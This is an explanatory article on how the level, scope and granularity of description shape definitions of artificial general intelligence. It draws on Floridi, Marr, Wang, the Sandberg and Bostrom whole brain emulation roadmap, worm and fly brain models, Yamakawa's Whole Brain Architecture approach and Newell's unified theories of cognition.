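# Levels of Abstraction and Granularity in Defining Artificial General Intelligence

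## What it means to choose a level of description

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is general rather than confined to particular tasks, but researchers disagree about what "general" and "intelligence" mean. The disagreement matters in practice because a definition influences the path of research, as the computer scientist Pei Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s aimed to build computers broadly comparable with the human mind. After several ambitious projects fell short, the mainstream turned to practical problems and to single abilities such as planning or vision. Wang describes "AGI", along with "human-level AI" and "strong AI", as a new name for the old aim. None of these names has a definition that everyone accepts.

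Most definitions of AGI compare machines to the human mind. No machine will resemble a person in every respect, down to the biochemistry, so anyone who defines AGI this way has to decide which similarities matter. These could include brain structure, behavior, the problems people can solve, and the general principles that might underlie their thinking.

A person and a pocket calculator each multiply 27 by 14 and get 378. The person splits 14 into 10 and 4, gets 270 and 108, and adds them. The calculator, if its chip works in binary, doubles 27 repeatedly and adds 54, 108 and 216. The person sometimes forgets to carry the 2 from 4 × 7, writes 88 instead of 108, and ends up with 358. The calculator does not make that mistake, but it rounds answers that are too long for its display. The person computes with neurons and the calculator with transistors. We cannot say whether they are doing the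 same thing until we decide which of these facts matter.

### Level, scope and granularity

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi offers a way to specify a level of description explicitly. His basic unit is the observable, which consists of a variable, the set of values it can take, and a statement of the feature it stands for. The statement is needed because two people might both record height as a number *h*, one in feet and the other in metres, and they would then have different observables despite using the same variable. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables or, less formally, the set of features that a description keeps.

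One level for the arithmetic example has three observables, the two factors and the answer, all whole numbers. Floridi then adds a rule, the system's "behaviour", that specifies which combinations of values can occur. Here the rule is that the answer equals the first factor times the second, and it holds for both the calculator and a careful person. Adding a fourth observable, the list of partial products, distinguishes the person from the calculator, because the person's list is (270, 108) and the calculator's is (54, 108, 216).

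The right level depends on the purpose. Floridi's wine taster records acidity and colour, while a buyer of the same wine records region, vintage and price. Some levels are still better than others. Floridi imagines someone watching chess who can see only which column each piece is in. To this observer, a bishop's move looks like a rook's move along a row, a rook moving up its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen at random. Someone who logged the calculator's first factor and its answer, but not the second factor, would have the same problem. The entry 27 would appear with 378 on one occasion and 81 on the next for no visible reason, even though the calculator is perfectly regular.

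For Floridi, the level also determines scope and granularity. Keeping them separate helps when comparing definitions of AGI. Scope is the range of tasks, environments or faculties that a definition covers, and what it counts as part of the system. Granularity is the size of the smallest units that a description distinguishes. Floridi illustrates granularity with a traffic light. One observer records red, amber or green, and another records the wavelength. The wavelength record contains more information because each colour covers a band of wavelengths.

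All three can vary independently. Suppose an observer records only questions and answers, takes one whole calculation as the unit, and widens the scope. The person and the calculator nearly always agree on two-digit products, but the calculator can answer almost none of the questions that one might ask a person. The boundary of the system matters too, since a person multiplies better with pencil and paper than without.

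Suppose instead that the scope stays at the single product 27 × 14 and the observer records the steps. The two parties match if the steps are described coarsely, because both form partial products and add them up, but they differ if the steps are described digit by digit. The level can also change while the scope and unit stay fixed. If the scope is one product and the unit is the whole calculation, the parties match when the observer records the answer but differ when the observer records the time taken.

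Engineers use levels to keep large systems manageable. Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, define a level as a vocabulary complete enough to explain how a system works in its own terms. A driver explains a car by its wheel and pedals, while a mechanic explains it by its components. A full model of one transistor may have more than 300 parameters, but once a designer has laid out a logic gate, the useful information is reduced to a truth table and a file of delays. Uncertainty disappears along with the detail, which is why a calculator keeps giving the same answer to the same calculation even though its transistors differ slightly.

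The levels in a chip have clean borders because engineers put them there. Nobody designed the borders in a brain, so it is harder to divide up in this way. Serb and Prodromakis ask how an experimenter studying a brain circuit can know she is not explaining it "in units of 1.5 gates".

### Marr's three levels and multiple realisability

The best-known scheme of levels in the study of minds comes from the vision researcher David Marr. His computational level covers what a system computes and why. His algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. His implementation level covers the physical device. Marr explained the scheme with a cash register, which adds prices rather than multiplying them because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and returning an article should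 cancel its price. Conditions like these single out addition. Fourteen articles at 27 pence cost 378 pence whatever device does the sum and whatever procedure it uses.

Marr took the levels to be only loosely connected. A child and a cash register can add by the same right-to-left procedure in different materials, and a single chip can run many procedures, so an explanation has to be given at the appropriate level. Explaining the answer 358 requires describing the procedure that produced it. The answer is also evidence about that procedure, since different methods fail differently. A dropped carry suggests someone working in decimal digits and would be an odd mistake for a machine that doubles and adds in binary.

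The number of levels is partly the theorist's choice. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr counted four, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware. Serb and Prodromakis use five for AI systems, from device physics up to goals and behaviour.

In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson raise a more serious objection. They argue that Marr's scheme treats problem solving as a repeatable process, with a fixed method for each kind of problem. People don't solve problems this way. Someone who meets 27 × 14 a second time may simply remember 378, or may subtract 14 from 28 × 14. On this view, there is no single algorithm to describe at Marr's middle level. The three accept that each small step may follow a predetermined algorithm, but deny that the whole solution does. Their objection therefore applies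 to theories that assign one algorithm to each problem, and still allows algorithmic description at a fine grain.

Philosophers call the loose link between function and material multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines it as the claim that many distinct physical kinds, including various brain states and electronic states, can be the basis of a given psychological kind, such as pain. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s to argue against identifying kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) compares a mind to a watch, which is a watch because of what it does, whatever its parts are made of. On this view, everything that has a mind is still a physical object, just as every watch is.

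The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the ordinary version from a more radical one, in which a single nervous system might realise the same mental kind through different physical states at different times. If so, even one person's multiplying would have no fixed physical description.

Nobody doubts that neurons and transistors can both multiply, but mental capacities are more contentious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science judges that memory is probably multiply realisable and that water is not. It also reports an early objection that if all examples of memory resemble one another, perhaps they share some physical or neural property after all. The dispute depends partly on how finely memory is defined. A calculator's registers qualify if memory means holding one partial product while working out the next, but not if it must also fade within seconds and mix up similar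 items, as people's short-term memory does.

If intelligence is multiply realisable, meaning that it can have many physical bases, a machine need not copy the brain to be intelligent. Anyone defining AGI still has to specify which functions make up intelligence.

### What a working definition has to do

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word, which surveys can establish. It is easy to define "AI" this way as whatever AI researchers have been doing, and that is good enough for a journal editor deciding whether a submission belongs in the journal. A working definition prescribes how to use a word, and so sets the goal of a research project. "Whatever AI researchers have been doing" can't set that goal, because they have been doing too many different things. In Wang's view, even researchers who think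 the debate is a waste of time have a working definition, which shows in the problems they pick and the tests they accept.

To judge working definitions, Wang borrows from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar difficulty with "probability". Carnap called the remedy explication, which he described in 1950 as turning a more or less inexact concept into an exact one (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He set four requirements for the exact concept, and Wang adapts each to intelligence.

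The first criterion is similarity to common usage. A definition of intelligence must apply to ordinary human beings, but it cannot rest on properties that only humans have, because people also talk sensibly about intelligent animals and possible intelligent aliens. It must also exclude some things. Wang observes that most people do not regard a conventional program for arithmetic as intelligent, so a definition that ranks a calculator above every mathematician departs too far from common usage.

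An exact definition draws a usable boundary, or at least gives guidance on degrees of intelligence. Wang therefore advises against defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", which are no clearer. Fruitfulness matters most for a research goal, because the definition should help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Wang values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use.

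These requirements can conflict. "Intelligence is the ability to multiply correctly" is simple and exact but fails the similarity requirement. Wang expects each researcher to find a compromise, like a weighted sum in which the weights are a matter of judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap used simplicity only to choose among candidates that already met the other three requirements. On Wang's looser reading, two researchers can accept all four requirements and still choose different definitions.

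### Wang's five types of definition

In Wang's account, every working definition of AI corresponds to an abstraction of the human mind. To compare these abstractions, he describes any agent, human or machine, as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩. P is the sequence of percepts the agent receives over a period, S is the sequence of its internal states, and A is the sequence of its actions. In the example, the person's percepts include the sight of "27 × 14", and their actions include writing "378". The calculator's percepts are key presses, its states are the contents of its circuits, and its actions are what appears on the display.

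Each type of definition uses a different sense of C ≈ H, which means that the computer (C) is similar to the human (H). Capital letters stand for whole sequences and small letters for single moments within them.

| Type | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Sᶜ ≈ Sᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | Given similar inputs, the machine goes through states like those of the brain and produces similar outputs. |
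| Behaviour | Pᶜ ≈ Pᴴ, Aᶜ ≈ Aᴴ | The streams of input and output are similar, whatever happens inside. |
| Capability | For some moments i and j: pᵢᶜ ≈ pⱼᴴ, aᵢᶜ ≈ aⱼᴴ | The machine produces a similar solution to a similar problem. |
| Function | For some moments i and j: aᵢᶜ = fᶜ(pᵢᶜ), aⱼᴴ = fᴴ(pⱼᴴ), fᶜ ≈ fᴴ | The mapping from problem to solution is similar, even where the particular problems and solutions differ. |
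| Principle | Aᶜ = Fᶜ(Pᶜ), Aᴴ = Fᴴ(Pᴴ), Fᶜ ≈ Fᴴ | The mapping from the whole of experience to the whole of behaviour is similar. |

The calculator fails the structure condition because the states of its circuits are nothing like those of a brain. Wang objects that this type of definition ties intelligence too closely to humans. An engineer can reasonably aim to build a machine that flies, or one that flies as a bird does, but someone who confuses the two goals will reject good aircraft for not resembling birds.

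Whether a calculator meets the behaviour condition depends on how much behaviour is compared. If the record contains only one multiplication question and its answer, the calculator matches a person. But the condition covers streams of behaviour over a period. To satisfy it for an afternoon, a calculator would have to take several seconds over each sum, occasionally forget to carry a digit and perhaps complain about the repetition, none of which would make it better at arithmetic. Wang objects that human behaviour reflects biology and culture as well as intellect, so an intelligent alien would fail the condition. He also recognises a milder version, in which researchers look for behaviour that resembles a human's without requiring it to be indistinguishable.

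Capability is the condition that the calculator meets most easily, because it gets the same solution to the same problem as a person does. People in the 1940s called computers "giant electronic brains". But it is hard to say which problems need intelligence. If all of them do, AI becomes another name for computer applications. If only those that the human mind alone can solve do, a problem stops counting once a machine solves it, and multiplication would have stopped counting long ago.

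A scrap of paper with "27 × 14 = 378" on it would do as well as the calculator on that one problem. The function condition is more demanding because it compares mappings rather than single answers. The calculator meets it for multiplication, at least for numbers that fit its display. The person and the machine use different steps, but this doesn't matter because f only relates problems to solutions. AI textbooks list many other functions, among them reasoning, learning, planning and perception. Wang worries that researchers who specify each of these in isolation end up with parts that do not fit together. A person's ability to multiply is connected to other abilities, including the sense that 3,780 would be far too large.

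The calculator also fails the principle condition, because its earlier calculations don't affect later ones unless someone uses the memory key. The person had to learn to multiply, gets faster with practice and may eventually memorize this product. Wang's own definition of intelligence, as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, belongs to this type. The standing doubt about it is whether any neat principle underlies phenomena as varied as those of intelligence. Wang concedes that most people will remain unconvinced until a system built on such a principle is widely recognized as intelligent.

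Internal states appear in only one of the five conditions, and the sign ≈ does not specify how detailed the comparison should be. If S were described as "forms partial products, then adds them", the calculator would resemble the person in its internal states as well as its behaviour. Wang excludes this reading by tying the structure type to the brain. He groups models that borrow their internal organisation from psychology with the milder behaviour definitions, because their builders judge them against psychological data. Other researchers might reasonably draw that line elsewhere. Wang also holds that the five types set incompatible goals, not just different ones.

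Wang and colleagues recommend two levels of description for any theory of intelligence. The general level describes intelligence without assuming any particular medium, and the concrete level describes how it is realised in humans, computers, animals or groups. A theory of AGI then has to explain why any intelligent system should work in a certain way, and showing that people work that way is not enough. For example, the general theory might include the need for a system with limited memory to cope with numbers too long for it, but the fact that people sometimes forget to carry a digit when adding belongs to the description of humans.

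The same three researchers note that almost every approach to AGI takes some inspiration from human intelligence, but each relies on a description of the mind and brain that differs from the others in "level, scope, and granularity". They name these dimensions without defining them. They conclude that asking whether a design is human-inspired settles little, and that the real problem is identifying where the design is similar to human intelligence.

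## How much of the brain to copy

The most literal way to make a machine resemble a human mind is to copy the brain. Researchers working on whole brain emulation hope to scan a particular brain in detail and turn the scan into software that behaves as that brain would have. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*, following an Oxford workshop with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Even a very good copy leaves something out, so much of the roadmap concerns how detailed the copy has to be.

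A simulation, in their terms, reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal process that causes them, at some chosen level of description. The original moves from one state to the next by a rule *f*, and the model by a rule *F*. The model is a simulation if the same inputs lead to the same outputs within a tolerance. It is also an emulation if *F* and *f* are the same rule once we pair each state of the model with a state of the original. For example, a calculator simulates a careful person doing multiplication. An emulation would also reproduce the person's mental process, so it would sometimes fail to carry a digit for the same reason the person does.

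*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

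To build an emulation, a team would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. In principle, the team would not need to know how those parts together produce intelligence, although Sandberg and Bostrom accept that it would need some theory to recognise which data are relevant. The approach appeals to people who want AGI because they would have to work out which details of the brain matter rather than what intelligence is.

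### Eleven levels and what they cost

At the workshop, John Fiala proposed a series of levels of detail for emulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated, for most levels, the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the memory needed to store its state.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level representations and processes, as in "classic AI" | no estimate | no estimate |
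| 2. Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Also the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
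| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together into complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
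| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

An electrophysiological model (level 5) needs ten thousand times as many operations per second as a spiking network (level 4), and a metabolic model (level 6) needs a thousand times more than that. The level 5 estimate assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each requiring 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps per second. At level 6, the computer has to update the concentrations of 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom present these figures as orders of magnitude, but even the orders of magnitude are rough. Their table gives 10¹⁸ operations per second for the spiking network, although the entries multiply to 10¹⁹. Levels 4 and 5 need nearly the same amount of storage because a spiking network already requires storing 10¹⁵ connections.

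The choice of level also affected when they thought emulation might become affordable. If supercomputers kept improving at their pace at the time, $1 million would buy enough processing power for level 4 in 2019, level 5 in 2033 and level 6 in 2044. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates were 2042, 2068 and 2087.

Memory and the links between processors now limit brain simulation more than processing power does, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single graphics processor can manage, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a processor holds.

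Modeling the brain in finer detail makes the computing harder but the science easier in one respect, because physicists understand how molecules move, whereas nobody fully understands what a brain region computes. A detailed model needs vast quantities of simple data, while a coarse one needs a small quantity of data that is very hard to get, such as the content of someone's thoughts. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to require something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought early attempts might have to go down to level 8 or 9.

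### Where detail might stop mattering

The people polled were in effect guessing about scale separation. Two scales are separate when events on the smaller one affect the larger one only through a few summary quantities. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom. No such shortcut exists for a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep affecting large ones.

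Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off in the brain might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals strengthen or weaken could replace the underlying chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. They consider it less likely that a modeller could replace single neurons with minicolumns, which are small clusters of neurons in the cortex. They assume at least one cut-off exists above the level of the atom, and concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible without one. To find it, they suggest building a reference model at the highest possible resolution and removing detail until the behaviour changes.

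The computer scientist Leslie Smith argues in *Artificial general intelligence* that brains lack the clear boundaries engineers build between the layers of a computer. Neurotransmitter leaks from one synapse to another, and small molecules such as nitric oxide diffuse over wide areas and can quickly reconfigure a network.

Smith also cites an experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip, scoring each candidate by how the actual hardware performed. The resulting design relied on cross-talk between parts that should have been independent.

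Smith believes that general intelligence depends on this kind of interaction, together with randomness at the lowest level. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to stay alive and thrive in a complex, changing environment, and he thinks even a single-celled paramecium may have some of this capacity. The paramecium can take in a food particle only if the reactive parts of two jostling molecules meet before random motion carries the particle away. Because of chance events like this, an organism responds differently to nearly identical situations and can repeat the responses that worked best.

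Supporters of emulation can accept most of this. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for noise, and require only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original brain under similar noise. Smith himself wonders whether adding noise to a deterministic system would be enough. Modellers can also add the concentrations of chemicals that diffuse between synapses as further variables, which is roughly what happens at level 6. The objection rules out emulation only if, however low the level modelled, important effects still come from the levels below it. Smith does not show that they do, and he admits that it is unclear how interaction between levels contributes to general intelligence. His argument works better as a warning against choosing too coarse a level.

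### The worm: a wiring diagram without an emulation

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, ought to be the easiest test. It is usually said to have 302 neurons, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The first map of its wiring, published in 1986 after 15 years of work, contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms, but nobody has yet emulated the worm's full range of behaviour.

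One reason is that a wiring diagram shows the synapses that signals can travel along but omits much of what determines their actual routes. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses, the sort of leakage Smith describes. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act over seconds or hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

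The worm also fits the ladder badly, because researchers think that only a few of its neurons fire the all-or-nothing spikes that define level 4, while many others use graded signals. Its wiring is less fixed than people once supposed, since 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. This could mean that many individual connections are unimportant, or it could help explain why worms behave differently from one another.

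Adding biological detail has not solved the problem, because every new detail adds parameters that researchers have to measure. OpenWorm, a collaborative project launched in 2011, can model neurons down to their ion channels. Its contributors have recordings for only a small subset of those channels and infer the rest from other species. Their virtual worm crawls, but its body sends no sensory signals back to its nervous system.

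BAAIWorm, a 2024 model by Zhao and colleagues, has this feedback. Its 136 detailed neurons include 14 types of ion channel and drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, which zigzags like a real worm following a chemical trail. But the team could check its single-neuron models against recordings from only five neurons, and it adjusted the synapses until the network's activity matched recorded activity. The model is very fine-grained, but it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 per cent before they call a model "whole brain".

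Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling any biophysics. The networks predicted neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### The fly: a coarse model that mostly works

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet a much simpler kind of model has worked surprisingly well for it. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models about 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's central brain, using a wiring diagram with 50 million synaptic connections.

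Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit with a single voltage that drifts back to a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Firing either excites the neurons it connects to, raising their voltage, or inhibits them, lowering it, depending on which neurotransmitter the firing neuron probably uses. The size of the change is proportional to the strength of the connection. Most of the constants came from earlier research on flies, and the team left only one parameter free, the size of a single synapse's effect.

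This is close to the simplest form of level 4. The model has no neuromodulation, the slower chemical signals that change how neurons respond. It also has no spontaneous activity, so every neuron stays silent until stimulated. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier model that did simulate the brain at rest, but it had only 20,089 neurons and used connections predicted from images.

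Shiu and colleagues tested their model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz activated MN9 every time. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 became active in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. Adding a bitter taste suppressed the response, as it does in real flies.

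Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Real flies need five of the ten to start feeding on sugar. Silencing three of those five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20 per cent, and silencing a fourth had a smaller effect.

In a broader test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it had predicted no movement, 4 moved the proboscis anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It is more informative that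 the model identified 10 of the 14 types that moved the proboscis, with one false alarm.

The model's two failures among the ten known types probably both come from features that it leaves out. One involves a neuron called Phantom, which inhibits a second neuron that inhibits a third, and the third helps to drive MN9. In a living fly, activating Phantom probably releases the third neuron from inhibition. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The other failure involves Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cells.

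These tests suggest that the cut-off may depend on the behaviour. Simple spiking neurons account for most of a short circuit from taste to muscle, but apparently not for the parts that rely on background activity or slow chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom had already noted that an emulation might use different levels of detail in different parts. The model covers the whole central brain, but the experiments covered only two behaviours, feeding and grooming, and provide little evidence about learning or general intelligence.

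### What remains unknown

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Philip Shiu, replace the single ladder with seven separate scales. The scales measure how accurate a model's wiring is, what share of the neurons it includes, how many cell types it distinguishes, how its connections change, how detailed each neuron is, how much neuromodulation it has and how finely it divides time. Separate scales suit the evidence better, since the fly model would score high for wiring and zero for neuromodulation, and no existing model scores well on all seven. They also define a "minimal brain emulation" by the lowest scores a model needs on these scales to count as an emulation, regardless of how accurate it proves to be.

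Seventeen years after the roadmap, they still say it is unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. They want researchers to settle this in worms, young zebrafish and flies by collecting structural, molecular and functional data from the same animals. The functional data will be the hardest to get. A dead brain can be imaged under a microscope for as long as necessary, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough precision to pick out single spikes. In mammals, that will probably remain impossible for the foreseeable future.

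Mapping even just the wiring of a brain is expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for people to correct the automated tracing. Better software has since reduced the need for correction. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, human brain emulation is probably still a few decades away.

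### Flying, and flying like a bird

Even if a team emulated a human brain, Wang would still object that a definition of intelligence based on the brain is too centred on humans, like a definition of flight based on birds. If copying the brain were the only way to produce intelligence, he argues, the idea of AI would be ill-conceived, and people should speak of brain modelling instead.

The analogy shows that intelligence should not require resemblance to a brain, but not that a faithful copy of one would lack intelligence. One of the roadmap's criteria for success is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. Wang himself requires any definition of intelligence to apply to ordinary people, so it would be odd to deny that such a machine is intelligent. Emulation could therefore be one way to achieve AGI, even though it is not what the term means.

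Wang's second objection is that an accurate copy of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour depends on the body and on experience too. Sandberg and Bostrom can partly answer this, since they would connect the emulation to a simulated body and environment, and a scan of an adult brain should preserve most of that person's memories and skills. The objection is stronger against a generic brain assembled from average data, which would have no past of its own. Sandberg and Bostrom simply assume that the brain and some parts of the body are enough to produce accurate behaviour.

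### The Whole Brain Architecture approach

A second programme copies much less. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, describes a method that the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted since 2015. The aim is to build a human-like AGI by connecting machine learning modules the way the parts of the brain are connected.

Yamakawa consults the brain for a practical reason. There are too many ways to combine computational mechanisms to search them all, and the brain is a combination that works, so staying close to it narrows the search. He makes the same argument against the objection that AGI need not obey biological constraints, and adds that a brain-like architecture could still be a milestone that researchers agree on. Similarly, someone who has never seen an aircraft might sensibly start with birds, though this argument weakens once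 other designs work.

The approach works at what Yamakawa calls the mesoscopic level. A diagram of large regions, such as the neocortex and the cerebellum, contains too little information to reconstruct what the brain does. Modelling the inside of each neuron complicates the design and uses a lot of computing power. He chooses a smallest unit between these two levels, the "uniform circuit", which is a group of neurons of much the same type in the same region.

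Yamakawa has another reason for stopping at the level of uniform circuits. Software components need well-defined inputs, and a receiving neuron recognises chemically what type of neuron is contacting it. A programmer can therefore treat the signals from one uniform circuit as a single kind of input, like one argument passed to a function. This is about levels 2 and 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, coarser than most of the workshop thought emulation would require, but Yamakawa wants to reproduce how people think and act in general and doesn't need to preserve a particular person.

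Few people know enough about both neuroscience and programming to build such a system, so the method divides the work. Brain specialists prepare a "brain reference architecture", which programmers then use as a specification. The architecture has one part for anatomy and one for function.

The anatomical part is a map of information flow. Its nodes are circuits, which can be as small as a uniform circuit or as large as the whole visual cortex, and its arrows are bundles of nerve fibres. For each uniform circuit, the map records details such as the number of cells, the neurotransmitter and whether the cells excite or inhibit. Yamakawa calls the map "chimeric" because human data are incomplete, so it uses them mainly for the neocortex and relies on data from other primates and rodents for much of the rest.

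The functional part is a hypothetical component diagram, which assigns a job to each circuit and a meaning to each signal. Yamakawa's example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that many researchers think learn from reward. One circuit in the striatum corresponds to a component that calculates the value of possible actions, and a circuit in the substantia nigra, which sends out dopamine, corresponds to one that calculates the difference between the actual and expected reward. The dopamine pathway on the map becomes the error signal in the diagram.

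For most regions nobody knows the jobs in advance, and Yamakawa proposes a procedure for guessing them:

1. Researchers collect the anatomy of a region, decide what the region as a whole does, and check that some set of components could do it.
2. They break that overall function down into smaller ones in as many ways as they can think of that fit the anatomy.
3. They reject the versions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

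Anatomy limits what a circuit might be doing, but several arrangements of functions can fit the same connections, and neuroscientists often cannot yet rule out rival hypotheses. The database therefore accepts diagrams that contradict one another, provided that each meets its standards. A circuit may also play different parts in different tasks. Programmers must then combine programs built from different diagrams, since an AGI must use what it learns in one task to help with another. The shared map shows which components correspond to the same circuit, and programmers can either keep the more brain-like version or design a new one that combines the strengths of both.

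Yamakawa presents this mainly as a method, with few results so far. By 2021 researchers had used the method to find where rats and other mammals might keep track of their own position, and to interpret signals between areas of the neocortex. They had not yet produced a map of nearly the whole brain, diagrams to cover it or working software.

The method also assumes that a brain divides into components with separate jobs, which is the engineer's view that Smith warns against. Yamakawa admits that treating the brain like a designed object may not work, but replies that natural selection has given its mechanisms purposes. Thompson's chip weakens this reply, because selection gave its circuit a purpose too, and the circuit's parts still depended on one another in ways that no tidy diagram would include. One of the tests Yamakawa suggests could help settle the matter. Programmers would disable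 a component and compare the result with the symptoms of people with damage to the corresponding part of the brain.

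## Cognitive architectures as the level of comparison

Yamakawa starts with the anatomy of the brain and then works out what each circuit might do. Other researchers start with what a mind does and leave the anatomy until later. They want a machine to resemble a person in its cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed parts of a mind (its memory systems, processes and control) and how they interact across tasks. Multiplying 27 by 14 and planning a train journey require different knowledge, but a person uses the same architecture for both to recall facts, keep a few things in mind and decide what to do next.

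This level lies between neurons and behaviour. A builder can ignore most of the brain's biology but has to match more than a person's answers. Hake, Sibert and Stocco point out in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, though, that a few architectures, such as SPAUN and Leabra, are built from artificial neurons. Two of the best known, Soar and ACT-R, use larger components, such as a memory for facts, which researchers only later matched to brain regions.

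### Newell's argument for unified theories

The case for studying architectures comes largely from Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) commented on the papers from a psychology symposium. He thought the experiments were excellent but could not imagine them adding up to progress for the whole field (Mind Hacks, 2015). Psychologists would pick a phenomenon, such as people's ability to rotate an object in imagination or to see at a glance that there are three coins on a table. They would ask an either-or question about it, such as whether the process was conscious or unconscious, or whether it handled items one at a time or all at once.

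Answers of this kind do not together specify a mechanism. Suppose experiments show that people search a short list one item at a time, and that they take longer to mentally rotate an object through a larger angle. Even if both findings are right, we wouldn't know whether the two tasks use the same memory or how a person switches between them. Newell recommended building one program that performs many tasks. If its builder makes an assumption about memory to explain one result, that assumption then has to work for all the others.

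Newell developed the idea in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). In the *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, he argues that cognitive science had produced a massive number of good regularities and many "microtheories" to explain them, and that they urgently needed to be integrated. A unified theory should cover the full range of human perception, thought and action. His candidate was Soar, which he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

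A theory this broad cannot pass or fail on a single task. Newell drew up two overlapping lists of 13 conditions that the human architecture must satisfy, and Anderson and Lebiere (2004) reduced them to 12 in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*. These include flexible behaviour, real-time performance, a vast knowledge base and the ability to integrate knowledge. A pocket calculator, for example, meets the real-time condition but has almost no knowledge to integrate.

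Newell also separated levels by timescale. In his scheme, each level is roughly ten times slower than the one below, because a component has to go through several steps to produce anything a larger component can use. A neuron takes about a millisecond, a small circuit of neurons about 10 milliseconds, and the simplest deliberate act about 100 milliseconds. He grouped the levels into four bands.

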